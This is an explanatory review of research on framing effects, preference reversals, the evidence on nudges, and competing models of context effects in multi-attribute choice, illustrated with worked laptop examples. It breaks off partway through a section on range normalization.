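Tversky and Kahneman (1981) reported the best-known violation in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. Students imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the 152 students who read this version, 72% chose the sure programme.

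Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the sure programme 400 people would die, while the risky one carried a one-third chance of no deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600. Only 22% chose the sure programme. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently under the other wording. University faculty and physicians showed the same reversal.

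Barbara McNeil and colleagues (1982) found a similar effect when they gave people figures on two treatments for lung cancer. Of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 survive the operation and its aftermath and 34 are alive after five years. With radiation, all 100 survive the treatment but only 22 are alive after five years. The share of participants who preferred radiation was 18% when the figures were given as numbers of survivors and 44% when they were given as numbers of deaths. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that cutting the immediate risk of death from 10% to zero seems a bigger improvement than raising survival from 90% to 100%. The wording affected experienced physicians as much as patients.

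### How prospect theory explains it

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which they published in 1979, divides a choice into two steps. People first frame the options, which includes settling on a reference point, and then evaluate each outcome as a gain or loss from that point. An option with probability p of outcome x and probability q of outcome y has the value

π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y)

where v is the subjective value of an outcome and π is the weight that people give to a probability. The value function has a curve, so the difference between gaining $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between gaining $110 and $120, and the same goes for losses. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, a property called loss aversion. The weights exceed the true probabilities when these are small and fall short of them when they are moderate or large.

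In the disease problem, the word "saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so every survivor is a gain, while "die" sets it at no deaths, so every death is a loss. To see how this reverses the choice, suppose that saving x lives has a value of √x, that x deaths have a value of −2√x, and that people weight probabilities correctly.

| Frame | Sure programme | Risky programme | Better option |
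|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | √200 = 14.1 | 1/3 × √600 = 8.2 | Sure |
| Deaths | −2 × √400 = −40.0 | 2/3 × (−2 × √600) = −32.7 | Risky |

The first 200 lives saved add more value than the next 400, so a one-third chance of saving everyone is worth less than saving 200 for certain. When the outcomes are described as deaths, the first 400 account for most of the harm, so risking another 200 seems worth it for a chance of none. If value changed in proportion to the number of lives saved or lost, the two programmes would tie in both frames.

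Loss aversion does not cause this reversal, because it doubles both values in the second row and leaves their order unchanged. It matters when a single option mixes gains and losses, as when people refuse an even bet on a coin toss. The probability weights do contribute to the reversal, because giving a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths less than its full weight makes the risky programme look even better.

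Framing can also change choices when all the outcomes are described as gains. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, players had a 25% chance of reaching the second stage of a game, where they could take $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45. They had to choose before the game began, and 74% chose the $30. Other participants chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. These are the same two bets, since 80% of 25% is 20%, but only 42% chose the $30. The two-stage description makes the $30 seem certain, although the player will probably not reach the second stage. One participant in ten played for real money.

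People can even choose a dominated option if the description hides the dominance. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and one between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% took the risky gain and the sure loss, a pair that is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When another 86 people chose between the two pairs with the amounts already combined, all of them took the better pair.

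### What the descriptions leave out

The two versions of the disease problem also differ in which outcome of the sure programme they leave out. "200 people will be saved" omits the 400 who will not be saved, and "400 people will die" omits the 200 who will live. Both versions state both outcomes of the risky programme. In prospect theory, the omission should not matter. *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021) explains that an outcome with a value of zero adds nothing to an option's total, and 400 people not saved is a gain of zero.

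The framing effect can grow, disappear or reverse depending on which outcomes a description includes. Some earlier studies suggested that it arises only when the descriptions are mismatched, with the good outcome in one frame and the bad outcome in the other. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) tested 81 variants on samples of 906 and 521 people and found that mismatched descriptions explain part of the effect, but that some of it remains when the descriptions match. In a poster on the same work, they conclude that prospect theory cannot account for the influence of mismatches. According to fuzzy-trace theory, which can account for it, people reduce the options to a simple gist, such as "some people live" against "some people live or nobody does".

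DeKay (2026), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, repeated the test with 1,697 people who closely matched the US census, 477 of whom saw complete descriptions of both options, and found all the earlier effects again. The original problem was also retested in 2014 by the Many Labs project, which repeated well-known psychology experiments in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people. It found a framing effect about half the size of the one in 1981. The effect is real, but the famous percentages exaggerate it, and part of it comes from what the option descriptions omit.

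### When a frame carries information

Another objection is that framing effects are real but don't necessarily show a mistake. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) point out that a speaker's choice between logically equivalent descriptions can still give the listener useful information. For example, people are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a listener can learn something about its past from the phrase. Sher and McKenzie therefore require frames to be information equivalent, meaning that the listener can't infer anything relevant to the choice from the speaker's wording. Otherwise, two people who respond differently to two frames may simply have different evidence. A shopper who reads "75% lean" on a pack of minced beef may reasonably infer that most mince is fattier. A patient may likewise take a surgeon's talk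 of survival rates as a sign of confidence in the operation.

If this explanation is right, people who are good at reading between the lines should respond more strongly to frames. *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 1,593 participants. In the first, participants read a report that girls and boys do equally well at maths. One version said that girls do as well as boys, which makes boys the standard of comparison, and the other reversed the two. Participants then said which group had more natural skill. Among those who did not cite the sentences comparing girls and boys as an influence on their answer, 77% chose boys when boys were the standard and 35% when girls were. Among those who did cite them, the figures were 51% and 29%.

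A separate test measured how well participants could infer a journalist's beliefs from this kind of wording. Those who scored higher were more likely to choose whichever group the report had used as the standard, as the information account predicts. But the writer's choice of word order adds almost nothing to the evidence in the report, which described test results from about seven million students. Participants may have correctly inferred what the writer seemed to believe and then given it too much weight.

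The account also applies to the disease problem. In 2014 the psychologist David Mandel found that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and that the framing effect disappeared when the text specified exact numbers. On that reading, at least 200 survivors is better than at least 400 deaths, so people have a good reason to switch choices. A complete description removes the ambiguity, because at least 200 survivors and at least 400 deaths among 600 people must mean exactly 200 and 400. The effect DeKay found with complete descriptions therefore needs another explanation. The two-stage game is also hard to explain through hints, since players knew the odds and watched the experimenters draw the balls. Information accounts for some framing effects but not all, which complicates the later question of whether a framed choice shows what is good for the person.

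### Choosing, pricing and judging alone

Preferences can also depend on how people express them, even when the wording of the options stays the same. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared people's choices between pairs of bets with the prices they put on each bet. Each pair had one bet with a good chance of a modest prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Of 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Two years later, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

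Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) later compared an 8/9 chance of winning $4 with a 1/9 chance of winning $40. When asked which bet they would rather play, 71% of participants chose the first. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 67% set a higher price on the second. So at least 38% chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. The main cause seems to be that people overprice long shots. Because a price is an amount of money, people probably focus more on the size of the prize when pricing than when choosing. Choosing and pricing both partly shape the rankings they are used to measure.

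Rankings also depend on whether people see the options together. In 1998 Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for sets of dinnerware in a clearance sale. One set had 24 pieces, all intact. The other had the same 24 pieces plus 16 more, nine of them broken, so it contained 31 intact pieces. People who saw both sets offered about $32 for the larger one and $30 for the smaller. People who saw only one set offered about $23 if it was the larger and $33 if it was the smaller.

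Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. A buyer who sees one set may not know whether 31 pieces is a lot, but can easily tell that broken cups are bad. Seeing both sets makes the extra pieces easy to value. When Vonasch and colleagues repeated the study in 2023, they again found that people who saw only one set valued the smaller set more, but people who saw both showed no significant preference for the larger set. The evidence that judging an option alone distorts its value is therefore stronger than the evidence that comparison corrects the distortion. The order of questions can also change answers, and researchers have tried to explain this effect with quantum models.

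### The dispute over nudges

Governments and companies use findings like these to design nudges, which are changes to how a choice is set up that steer people without removing any options. Common examples are default settings, reminders and simpler wording. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

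Critics replied that this average mostly reflects which results get published. Statmodeling's *The real problem of that nudge meta-analysis* explains that a small, noisy study can reach statistical significance only if its estimate is large, so averaging hundreds of published results inflates the figure. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, averaged across several statistical models of this bias and got d = 0.04. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, they got 0.11, with weak evidence that the average was above zero. For nudges that change the information people receive, a category that includes rewording, the average was zero. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got averages between −0.01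 and 0.08.

Some nudges can work even if the average effect is near zero. Szaszi and colleagues note that the effects vary enormously and name defaults as an exception to their pessimism. Joe, Leif and Uri (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, object to averaging such different studies at all, with or without a correction. The largest food effect in the data, d = 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions of pasta, while the smallest, −0.24, came from listing vegetarian dishes in a separate section of a menu. Their mean, 1.42, would not help anyone plan either change. The pasta figure is also misleading. According to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), it is so large because customers finished their plates, which made their scores nearly identical and shrank the standard deviation. Measured by calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80.

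Replication Index also challenges the corrections. The critics' models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, although 91% of the published estimates are positive. A curve centred near zero implies many negative effects that nobody published. The data fit equally well with many tiny positive effects, a few large ones and hardly any negative ones. In the critics' models, the positive effects alone average between 0.26 and 0.44.

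The point about symmetry is good, but those last figures are not very reassuring. The positive half of any bell curve centred on zero has a positive average, which rises as the curve widens. Szaszi and colleagues suggest that some of the width may come from publication bias. A planner also cannot know in advance whether a new nudge will fall in the positive half.

Larger syntheses have not settled the matter. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, describes an analysis by Hu and colleagues of 14 meta-analyses and 1,638 studies. The average effect in that analysis was 0.27, which barely changed under one correction for publication bias but fell to almost zero under another. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) found that the average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction, but it included financial incentives and training as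 well as nudges.

Complete records avoid the problem because they include the failures. DellaVigna and Linos obtained the results of 126 trials, covering 23 million people, from two units that run nudges for American governments. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that these nudges raised take-up of the desired behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for those in academic journals. This is the best evidence that typical nudges work, but with effects several times smaller than the published literature suggests. Nudges may not change preferences much, either. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that telling people about a nudge does not weaken it, but that its success depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours.

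## Can comparing options piece by piece explain all three effects?

In Tversky's elimination by aspects, people repeatedly choose a feature at random and discard the options that lack it, rather than weighing up whole options. Important features are more likely to be chosen. Suppose a buyer is comparing laptops by their speed and battery ratings, and the choices are A, at (40, 60), B, at (60, 40), and N, a near-copy of B at (62, 38). If the buyer first demands a speed of at least 55, A drops out and B and N remain. If the buyer first demands a battery rating of at least 55, B and N drop out and A is chosen. When the two demands are equally likely to come first, A keeps half of the buyers while B and N split the other half, which is the similarity effect.

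Elimination by aspects is a random utility model and obeys regularity, so it can't predict a rise in B's absolute share when the dominated laptop D, at (55, 35), is added. Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend therefore conclude in *Multialternative Decision Field Theory* (2001) that the attraction effect rules it out. In Tversky and Simonson's 1993 model, each option earns credit for its advantages over the others and loses more for its disadvantages. This model explains the attraction and compromise effects, but Roe and colleagues proved that it cannot produce the similarity effect.

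### Decision field theory: switching attention and inhibition

Roe and colleagues proposed the first single theory to account for all three effects. It is an evidence accumulation model, in which support for each option builds up over time until one is chosen. Such models predict both which option is chosen and how long the decision takes.

At each moment the buyer thinks about one attribute, and attention switches between attributes at random. An option's valence is its rating on the current attribute minus the average rating of the other options. In matrix form,

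V(t) = C M W(t)

where M holds the buyer's ratings, W(t) has a 1 for the attribute in mind and a 0 for the other, and C does the subtraction. For the laptops, the valences are as follows.

| Third laptop | Attribute in mind | A | B | Third laptop's valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (55, 35) | Speed | −17.5 | +12.5 | +5 |
| D (55, 35) | Battery | +22.5 | −7.5 | −15 |
| E (80, 20) | Speed | −30 | 0 | +30 |
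| E (80, 20) | Battery | +30 | 0 | −30 |
| N (62, 38) | Speed | −21 | +9 | +12 |
| N (62, 38) | Battery | +21 | −9 | −12 |

Each option adds up its valences, but old support gradually leaks away and the options inhibit one another. With D on offer, B's support P changes like this:

P_B(t+1) = 0.94 × P_B(t) − s_BA × P_A(t) − s_BD × P_D(t) + V_B(t+1)

The s terms set the strength of the inhibition, which is greater between options that are closer together.

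The similarity effect comes from the buyer switching attention between speed and battery life. Preferences for B and N rise together while the buyer thinks about speed and fall together while the buyer thinks about battery life, so B and N split the choices made when speed has had more attention, and A gets the rest.

Decision field theory needs inhibition to explain the attraction effect. A beats D by 25 points on one attribute and trails it by 15 on the other, while B leads D by 5 on both, so A and B are each 10 points ahead of D in total. If the buyer spends equal time on both attributes, A and B each gain 2.5 on average and D loses 5. Any theory that adds up differences has to break this tie between A and B. In decision field theory, D's support falls below zero and, if we ignore the links between options, settles at about −83, where the leak balances the losses. Inhibition subtracts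 a fraction of a rival's support, so D's negative support raises the support for A and B. In their main simulations, Roe and colleagues set the strength of inhibition at 0.025 for close options and 0.001 for distant ones. At those settings, D would add about 2.1 units per step to B's support and less than 0.1 to A's.

The compromise effect also depends on inhibition. B is exactly halfway between A and E, so its valence is always zero, while A and E take turns in the lead. The model adds a random input, which can represent passing thoughts about other features. Without it, one of the extremes would always be ahead, and B wins most often only if this input outweighs the swings between A and E. B has strong inhibitory links to both extremes, but A and E are far apart and barely affect each other. When the random input raises B, B pushes both extremes down, and when it lowers B, both rise. A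 and E therefore tend to do well at the same moments, so they split the wins at those moments, while B gets the rest.

Usher and McClelland (2004), in *Loss Aversion and Inhibition in Dynamical Models of Multialternative Choice*, object to the boost from negative support because neurons signal by firing and can't fire less than zero times a second. McClelland had also seen negative signals make the whole network oscillate in an earlier model of how people recognise words. A few active words pushed all the others below zero, and those others then began to excite one another. Noguchi and Stewart (2018), in *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, defend the theory by noting that neurons can drop below the threshold level of firing, which might serve as a negative signal.

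A second decoy creates a stranger problem. Suppose the shop adds a laptop that is worse than D on both attributes. Support for the new laptop becomes negative, which raises support for D. D then lowers support for B, so the second decoy should help A. Noguchi and Stewart found this improbable but knew of no experiment that had tested it.

Usher and McClelland also doubt that one rule relating inhibition to distance can produce all three effects. For the laptops, inhibition would have to be strong between B and D, still substantial between B and A, and weak between A and E. They concede that such a rule may exist. But strong inhibition between close options weakens the similarity effect, so settings that help produce one effect weaken another.

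### The leaky competing accumulator: loss aversion

Usher and McClelland's alternative keeps the switching attention and the leak. It resets negative support to zero and gives every pair of options the same inhibition, so D can no longer boost B. Loss aversion does that work instead. The buyer compares each laptop with each of the others, and a deficit counts for more than a lead of the same size. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a lead of x is worth

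V(x) = z, where z = log(1 + x)

and a deficit of x is worth

V(−x) = −(z + z²)

While the buyer thinks about one attribute, B's input is the value of its lead or deficit against each rival, plus a constant of 0.75 that keeps the totals from being negative:

I_B = V(B against A) + V(B against D) + 0.75

B's support, a_B, then follows

a_B(t+1) = 0.94 × a_B(t) + 0.06 × [I_B − β(a_A(t) + a_D(t)) + noise]

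where β is the strength of the inhibition.

The squared term makes large trade-offs unattractive. Gaining 20 points on one attribute and losing 20 on the other lowers a laptop's total by 0.03, while a 40-point exchange lowers it by 0.11. When E is on offer, B's comparisons involve two 20-point exchanges, which give it a total of −0.07. A and E each have one 20-point and one 40-point exchange, which give them −0.15, so B, the middle option, has the highest total. When D is on offer, B is at least as good as D on both attributes, while A is slower than D. Leaving out the constant, B's total is 0.06, A's is 0.03 and D's is −0.24.

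With N on offer, loss aversion works against the similarity effect. A's comparisons involve two large exchanges and B's only one, so A's total is −0.07 and B's is −0.03. Switching attention favors A, because A wins alone while B and N share their wins. The similarity effect appears only if this advantage outweighs A's lower total.

Usher and McClelland favour loss aversion partly because it also explains why people hold on to what they own. In a 1989 experiment by Jack Knetsch, people who could choose between a mug and a chocolate bar split 56% to 44%. Among people who already had one and could swap it for the other, about 90% kept what they had. Distance-dependent inhibition can't explain this, because the distance between the mug and the chocolate is the same whichever one a person owns. Decision field theory can give the owned object an initial advantage, but this fades as the person deliberates,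 whereas some people have stuck with their existing car insurance for years.

Tsetsos, Usher and Chater (2010), in *Preference reversal in multiattribute choice*, simulated both models and judged the leaky competing accumulator, which Usher had helped to create, the more robust. The main objection to it is that the three effects also appear in choices where nobody can lose anything. Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote (2014), in *The Multiattribute Linear Ballistic Accumulator Model of Context Effects in Multialternative Choice*, describe experiments in which people had to pick the largest of three rectangles, or the likeliest of three criminal suspects given the strength of two eyewitness reports. Weak evidence against a suspect from one witness is not a loss to the person judging the case, yet all three effects appeared in both tasks. In the suspect task, people picked the target in 53% of attraction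 trials and the competitor in 40%. The corresponding figures were 51% and 31% for similarity, and 48% and 38% for compromise.

Loss aversion may also be less stable than the model requires. Noguchi and Stewart describe experiments on gambles in which people were more sensitive to losses when the losses covered a narrower range than the gains. Loss aversion was weak or absent when the two ranges were equal, and it reversed when losses had the wider range.

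### The linear ballistic accumulator: weighted differences

Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote built their own model on the linear ballistic accumulator, a simpler race model that Brown and Heathcote (2008) introduced in *The simplest complete model of choice response time*. Support for each option grows at a constant rate, and the first option to reach a threshold is chosen. The starting points and rates vary only between decisions, so researchers can calculate choice probabilities and decision times from formulas instead of simulating thousands of decisions.

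The multiattribute version sets each option's average speed by comparing it with every rival on every attribute:

speed of B = I₀ + sum of w × (u_B − u_rival)

Here I₀ is a constant, u is the subjective value of a rating, and the weight w = exp(−λ × |u_B − u_rival|) shrinks as the difference grows. Each point of difference therefore gets more attention when the difference is small. The decay rate λ is lower for disadvantages than for advantages, so disadvantages weigh more.

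This breaks the tie between A and B. Suppose we take the ratings at face value and set λ to 0.05 per point for advantages and 0.03 for disadvantages. B's two 5-point leads over D keep most of their weight and add 7.8 to B's speed. A's 25-point lead over D shrinks to 7.2, and its 15-point deficit subtracts 9.6, so adding D slows A down.

But these weights don't produce a similarity effect. In the model, B and N should lose value because each has a small, heavily weighted disadvantage against the other, while A has only large disadvantages. That requires a 2-point exchange to lower an option's value more than a 22-point exchange does, so the weights have to fall much faster with distance. Distant options then hardly matter, and when E is available, B loses value to two options 20 points away while A loses value to only one, which reverses the compromise effect. The model also has a curve relating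 ratings to subjective values, which can help by making balanced options worth more than lopsided ones such as E.

According to Noguchi and Stewart, Tsetsos and colleagues showed in 2015 that for every reasonable combination of the model's settings, a small change in the options' ratings could reverse the attraction effect. Noguchi and Stewart count this against the model because they knew of no such reversal in experiments. Reversed attraction effects, called repulsion effects, do occur, for example when a decoy resembles the target in kind rather than amount, but this isn't evidence that they occur where the model predicts them.

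Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote reject the leaky competing accumulator's assumption of loss aversion, but their model keeps a version of it by giving disadvantages more weight than advantages. They don't attribute this extra weight to the pain of losing something, so they can apply the assumption to choices between rectangles.

### Decision by sampling: counting wins

The three models above all use the size of the differences between ratings. Noguchi and Stewart's multialternative decision by sampling mainly uses their direction. In this model, the buyer compares two values of one attribute and gives the option with the better value one unit of support, whether it won by 10 points or 40. The buyer compares similar options more often and tends to overlook very small differences.

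A simplified count shows how these assumptions work together. When one laptop beats another on an attribute, it scores the weight of that pair. The weight is 2 for close pairs, 1 for pairs about as far apart as A and B, and 0.5 for the distant extremes, A and E. Differences of 2 points or less do not count.

| Laptops on offer | A's wins | B's wins | Third laptop's wins | A | B | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
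| A and B | B on battery (1) | A on speed (1) | – | 1 | 1 | – |
| With D | B (1) and D (1) on battery | A on speed (1), D on speed (2) and battery (2) | A on speed (1) | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| With E | B (1) and E (0.5) on battery | A on speed (1), E on battery (1) | A (0.5) and B (1) on speed | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| With N | B (1) and N (1) on battery | A on speed (1) | A on speed (1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

B scores highest in the attraction and compromise sets, and A scores highest in the similarity set, as the three effects require. Changing the rules shows which assumption each effect depends on. If every pair had a weight of 1, B would still beat A by 3 to 2 in the attraction set, because B beats D twice and A beats D only once. But the compromise set would end in a three-way tie, so that effect depends entirely on comparing neighbours more often. If small differences counted, B and N would each gain 2 in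 the similarity set and overtake A, so the similarity effect depends on ignoring those differences.

The full model weights individual ratings instead of pairs. The chance of evaluating laptop B's speed is proportional to the sum of exp(−αd) over the other speeds in mind, where d is the difference as a fraction of the other speed and α sets how much similarity matters. The cut-off for small differences is also gradual, so a 10% lead wins half the time and a 20% lead wins more than 99% of the time. By this rule, B's lead over D would win 39% of comparisons on speed and 90% on battery life, so the count overstates how much D helps B. The differences between B and N would register less than 10% of the time. The buyer makes comparisons at random and stops once one laptop is far enough ahead of the average, which typically takes 2.5 comparisons. The model therefore predicts choice probabilities,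 and a score of 5 to 2 does not predict market share.

The simplified count also leaves out memory. In the full model, the buyer can compare B's speed with the speeds of laptops remembered from last week. These comparisons reduce D's influence, which would explain why people who know a product well show weaker attraction and compromise effects. They also make the size of a difference matter somewhat, because more remembered values can fall between two ratings that are far apart.

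To test the role of memory directly, researchers offered shoppers leaving a supermarket a choice between a 55% chance of £0.50 and a 15% chance of £1.50. The more prices on a shopper's receipt fell between £0.50 and £1.50, the more likely the shopper was to choose the larger prize. Grocery prices have no bearing on that choice, but remembered prices in that range would make £1.50 win more comparisons than £0.50. However, the researchers did not assign receipts at random, so shoppers who buy many items in that range might differ in other ways.

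Noguchi and Stewart also asked 503 people to choose between products such as mouthwash and light bulbs. As planned in advance, they excluded 150 people who answered a check question by choosing an option that was worse on every attribute. All three effects appeared among the remaining 353. The exclusions probably strengthened the attraction effect, because people who don't notice that one option dominates another have no reason to respond to a decoy.

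*Multi-Attribute Decision by Sampling* (Ronayne and Brown, 2016) starts from the same idea but assumes that people compare whole products. Buyers guess from the choice set what else the market contains, call some of those products to mind, and give each option a point for every one it dominates. The presence of D suggests that the market contains more laptops that only B beats. A middle option dominates many products in the imagined market, and a near-copy such as N competes with B for the same points. In two experiments with a total of 1,200 participants, people's estimates of the market shifted with the choice set as the model predicts. Showing them other products beforehand also changed their choices enough to alter two of the three effects. The model treats the choice set as evidence about the market, much as Sher and McKenzie treat a speaker's wording as evidence, so it doesn't attribute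 people's responses to decoys to confusion.

### When the display decides what people compare

Most of these models were built to explain why the effects occur, but experiments with different layouts and formats have found the effects missing or reversed. In *Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects*, Trueblood, Liu and colleagues propose that the outcome depends on which comparisons people spend time on. In their model, the buyer compares two options on one attribute at any moment. The better option gains support at a rate equal to the difference between them, the worse one loses support at the same rate, and support for the third doesn't change. The model has no inhibition or loss aversion, and any difference, however small, affects support.

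The time spent on each comparison is random, but its average can depend on the difference between the two values. In one version of the model, people spend longer on similar values, with an average time of exp(−λ × difference). In another, they spend longer on dissimilar values, with an average time of log(1 + λ × difference). In a third, the average time is the same for all differences. The table shows the net support that A and B gain from comparisons with D, in rating points multiplied by time, for λ = 0.05 per point. The time units differ between rows, so only values in the same row can be compared.

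| Comparisons that get more time | A's gain from D | B's gain from D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| Similar values | 0.1 | 7.8 | Attraction |
| Dissimilar values | 11.9 | 2.2 | Repulsion |

When people spend more time comparing similar values, they spend much longer on B's two small advantages over D than on A's large one. If they instead spend more time on dissimilar values, they focus mostly on A's 25-point lead in battery life, and the decoy helps the competitor, A.

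The other two effects arise from variability in support. With E or N on offer, no laptop gains support on average, because each advantage comes with an equal disadvantage. But the target's support fluctuates more, which makes it more likely to cross the threshold first. When E is present, B takes part in two long comparisons with its neighbours, while A and E have one neighbour each. When N is present, A's comparisons with both rivals involve large differences, while B's comparison with N hardly changes its support.

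Trueblood, Liu and colleagues tested the model by steering people's attention. In three experiments with 317 participants in total, people chose between businesses that two financial advisers had rated. Before each choice, one group had to find the two businesses with the most similar ratings from each adviser, and another group had to find the two with the least similar. In the attraction experiment, the target's relative share was 55% in the first group and 47% in the second. The difference is in the predicted direction, but 47% is too close to 50% to be sure the effect reversed.

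In the similarity experiment, the model predicted a similarity effect in both groups, and the shares were 53% and 54%. In the compromise experiment, it predicted a reversal among people who looked for dissimilar ratings, but the middle option still had a relative share of 56% in that group, compared with 62% in the other. Trueblood, Liu and colleagues then checked where the options had been on the screen. In the group that looked for dissimilar ratings, the compromise effect was present only when the middle option was also in the middle row, where people could easily compare it with both of the others. This analysis was unplanned, so it suggests an explanation for the failed prediction but doesn't confirm it.

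Data from an earlier experiment support the idea that position matters. Seventy-five people repeatedly picked the largest of three rectangles, which were shown in a row in every possible order. The table gives the target's relative share for each order. T is the target, C is the competitor and D is the added rectangle, whichever effect is being tested.

| Order on screen | Attraction | Similarity | Compromise |
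|---|---|---|---|
| C T D | 56% | 60% | 57% |
| D T C | 63% | 64% | 59% |
| T D C | 59% | 60% | 56% |
| C D T | 50% | 55% | 48% |
| T C D | 42% | 52% | 47% |
| D C T | 37% | 47% | 41% |

All three effects occurred when the target was in the middle. When the competitor was in the middle, the attraction and compromise effects reversed and the similarity effect disappeared. The model reproduces this pattern if people are about 2.5 times as likely to compare neighbouring options as the two at the ends. Versions without either the preference for neighbours or the extra time for similar values wrongly predicted that people would choose the competitor more often than the target.

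Trueblood, Liu and colleagues present piece-by-piece comparison as one mechanism for all three effects, but in their simulations they needed a higher λ for the compromise effect than for the other two. To explain the reversals, Spektor and colleagues instead suggest that people start with a blurred impression of the options and that some displays keep it blurred for longer, which hides the target's advantage over the decoy. Nobody has yet turned that idea into a formal model. In the review *Theories of Context Effects in Multialternative, Multiattribute Choice*, Trueblood notes that most models of the effects already include attention in some form, so a shift in attention could reverse an effect in several of them.

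### Does looking at an option make people choose it?

Eye-tracking provides the most direct evidence for these theories. In 2014 Noguchi and Stewart recorded where people looked while choosing from attraction, compromise and similarity sets. People looked back and forth between two options on a single attribute before moving on to another pair. They did this most often with the most similar options. For the laptops, those would be B and D in the attraction set, B and each of its neighbours in the compromise set, and B and N in the similarity set. This fits both decision by sampling and the version of the attention model in which similar values get more time.

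Such recordings can't establish that looking affects the choice, since people may look at an option because they have already chosen it. They tend to look more and more at the option they are about to choose, a pattern called the gaze cascade, and they usually choose whatever they looked at last.

The attentional drift-diffusion model takes the first view. While a person looks at the left of two snacks, the balance x between them changes by

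x(t) = x(t−1) + d(r_left − θ × r_right) + noise

where r is how much the person likes each snack, d sets the speed, and θ, between 0 and 1, discounts the snack that is out of view. When the person looks right, the discount applies to the left snack instead. Experiments that manipulated how long people looked at each option, or how much it stood out, found that people were more likely to choose the option that got more attention.

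In *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026) tested two further predictions of this model, which Krajbich had helped to develop. The first is that looking matters more when both snacks are appealing, because the discount then removes more value. If θ is 0.3 and the snacks rate 8 and 7, looking from one to the other changes the balance by 10.5 per step, before scaling by d. If they rate 2 and 1, it changes by only 2.1. The last glance should therefore predict the choice better when both snacks are well liked, but it did not do so in four datasets from earlier experiments.

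The model's second prediction is that people who choose the snack they had rated lower will usually have spent extra time looking at it, because the extra looking has to make up for its lower value. But people looked longer at the snack they chose by about the same margin whether they had rated it higher or lower.

Zylberberg and colleagues then tried a model in which gaze has no influence on the choice. The person decides, the eyes move to the chosen snack, and the hand presses the key slightly later. This model reproduces the gaze cascade, the link between the last glance and the choice, and both of the new results. It also implies that people should be even more likely to look at the chosen snack just after pressing the key, and most participants were. But it underestimates how well total looking time predicts the choice, and it can't explain why, when people looked only two or three times,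 a longer first look made them more likely to choose that snack. Zylberberg and colleagues conclude that gaze before a response probably reflects both the process of deciding and what happens after the decision is made.

These results weaken one argument for decision by sampling. Noguchi and Stewart chose a stopping rule based on one option's lead over the others partly because, in simulations, only such a rule produced a gaze cascade. If the cascade mostly happens after the decision, it is weak evidence about how people stop deliberating. This problem has less effect on the evidence that people compare similar options in pairs, because people who look back and forth between B and D are not simply settling on a winner. The snack experiments also offered only two options at a time and did not list their attributes, so they don't test whether comparing similar options causes context effects.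 The experiments that steered people towards similar or dissimilar ratings come closer to testing this, and they changed the attraction effect by about nine percentage points.

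## Do the effects come from how the mind scales values?

Models that compare options piece by piece take the ratings as given and explain context effects by how people use them. Other theories place the effects earlier, in how the brain represents a rating. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second. If it used one fixed scale for everything from chocolate bars to houses, all chocolate bars would produce nearly the same signal. A scale that adjusts to the options at hand avoids this problem. The eye adjusts in a similar way. Webb, Glimcher and Louie point out in *The Normalization of Consumer Valuations* that a newspaper looks the same in a dark room and in bright sunlight, although it reflects far more light in the sun.

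Neuroscientists call this kind of adjustment normalization, and it has two main versions. Range normalization scales each value relative to the difference between the highest and lowest values present, while divisive normalization scales it relative to the total of all the values present.

### Stretching the scale to fit the options

Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012), in *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice*, propose that the neurons representing an attribute adjust to the options on offer. In the simplest case, the lowest rating produces their weakest response and the highest rating their strongest. The response to a rating x is then

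r(x) = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Each attribute has its own scale, and an option's value is the sum of the responses to its attributes. The table shows the results for laptops A (40, 60) and B (60, 40), alone and with each of the added laptops.

| Laptops on offer | Speed range | Battery range | A | B | Third laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 | 20 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | – |
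| With D (55, 35) | 20 | 25 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 |
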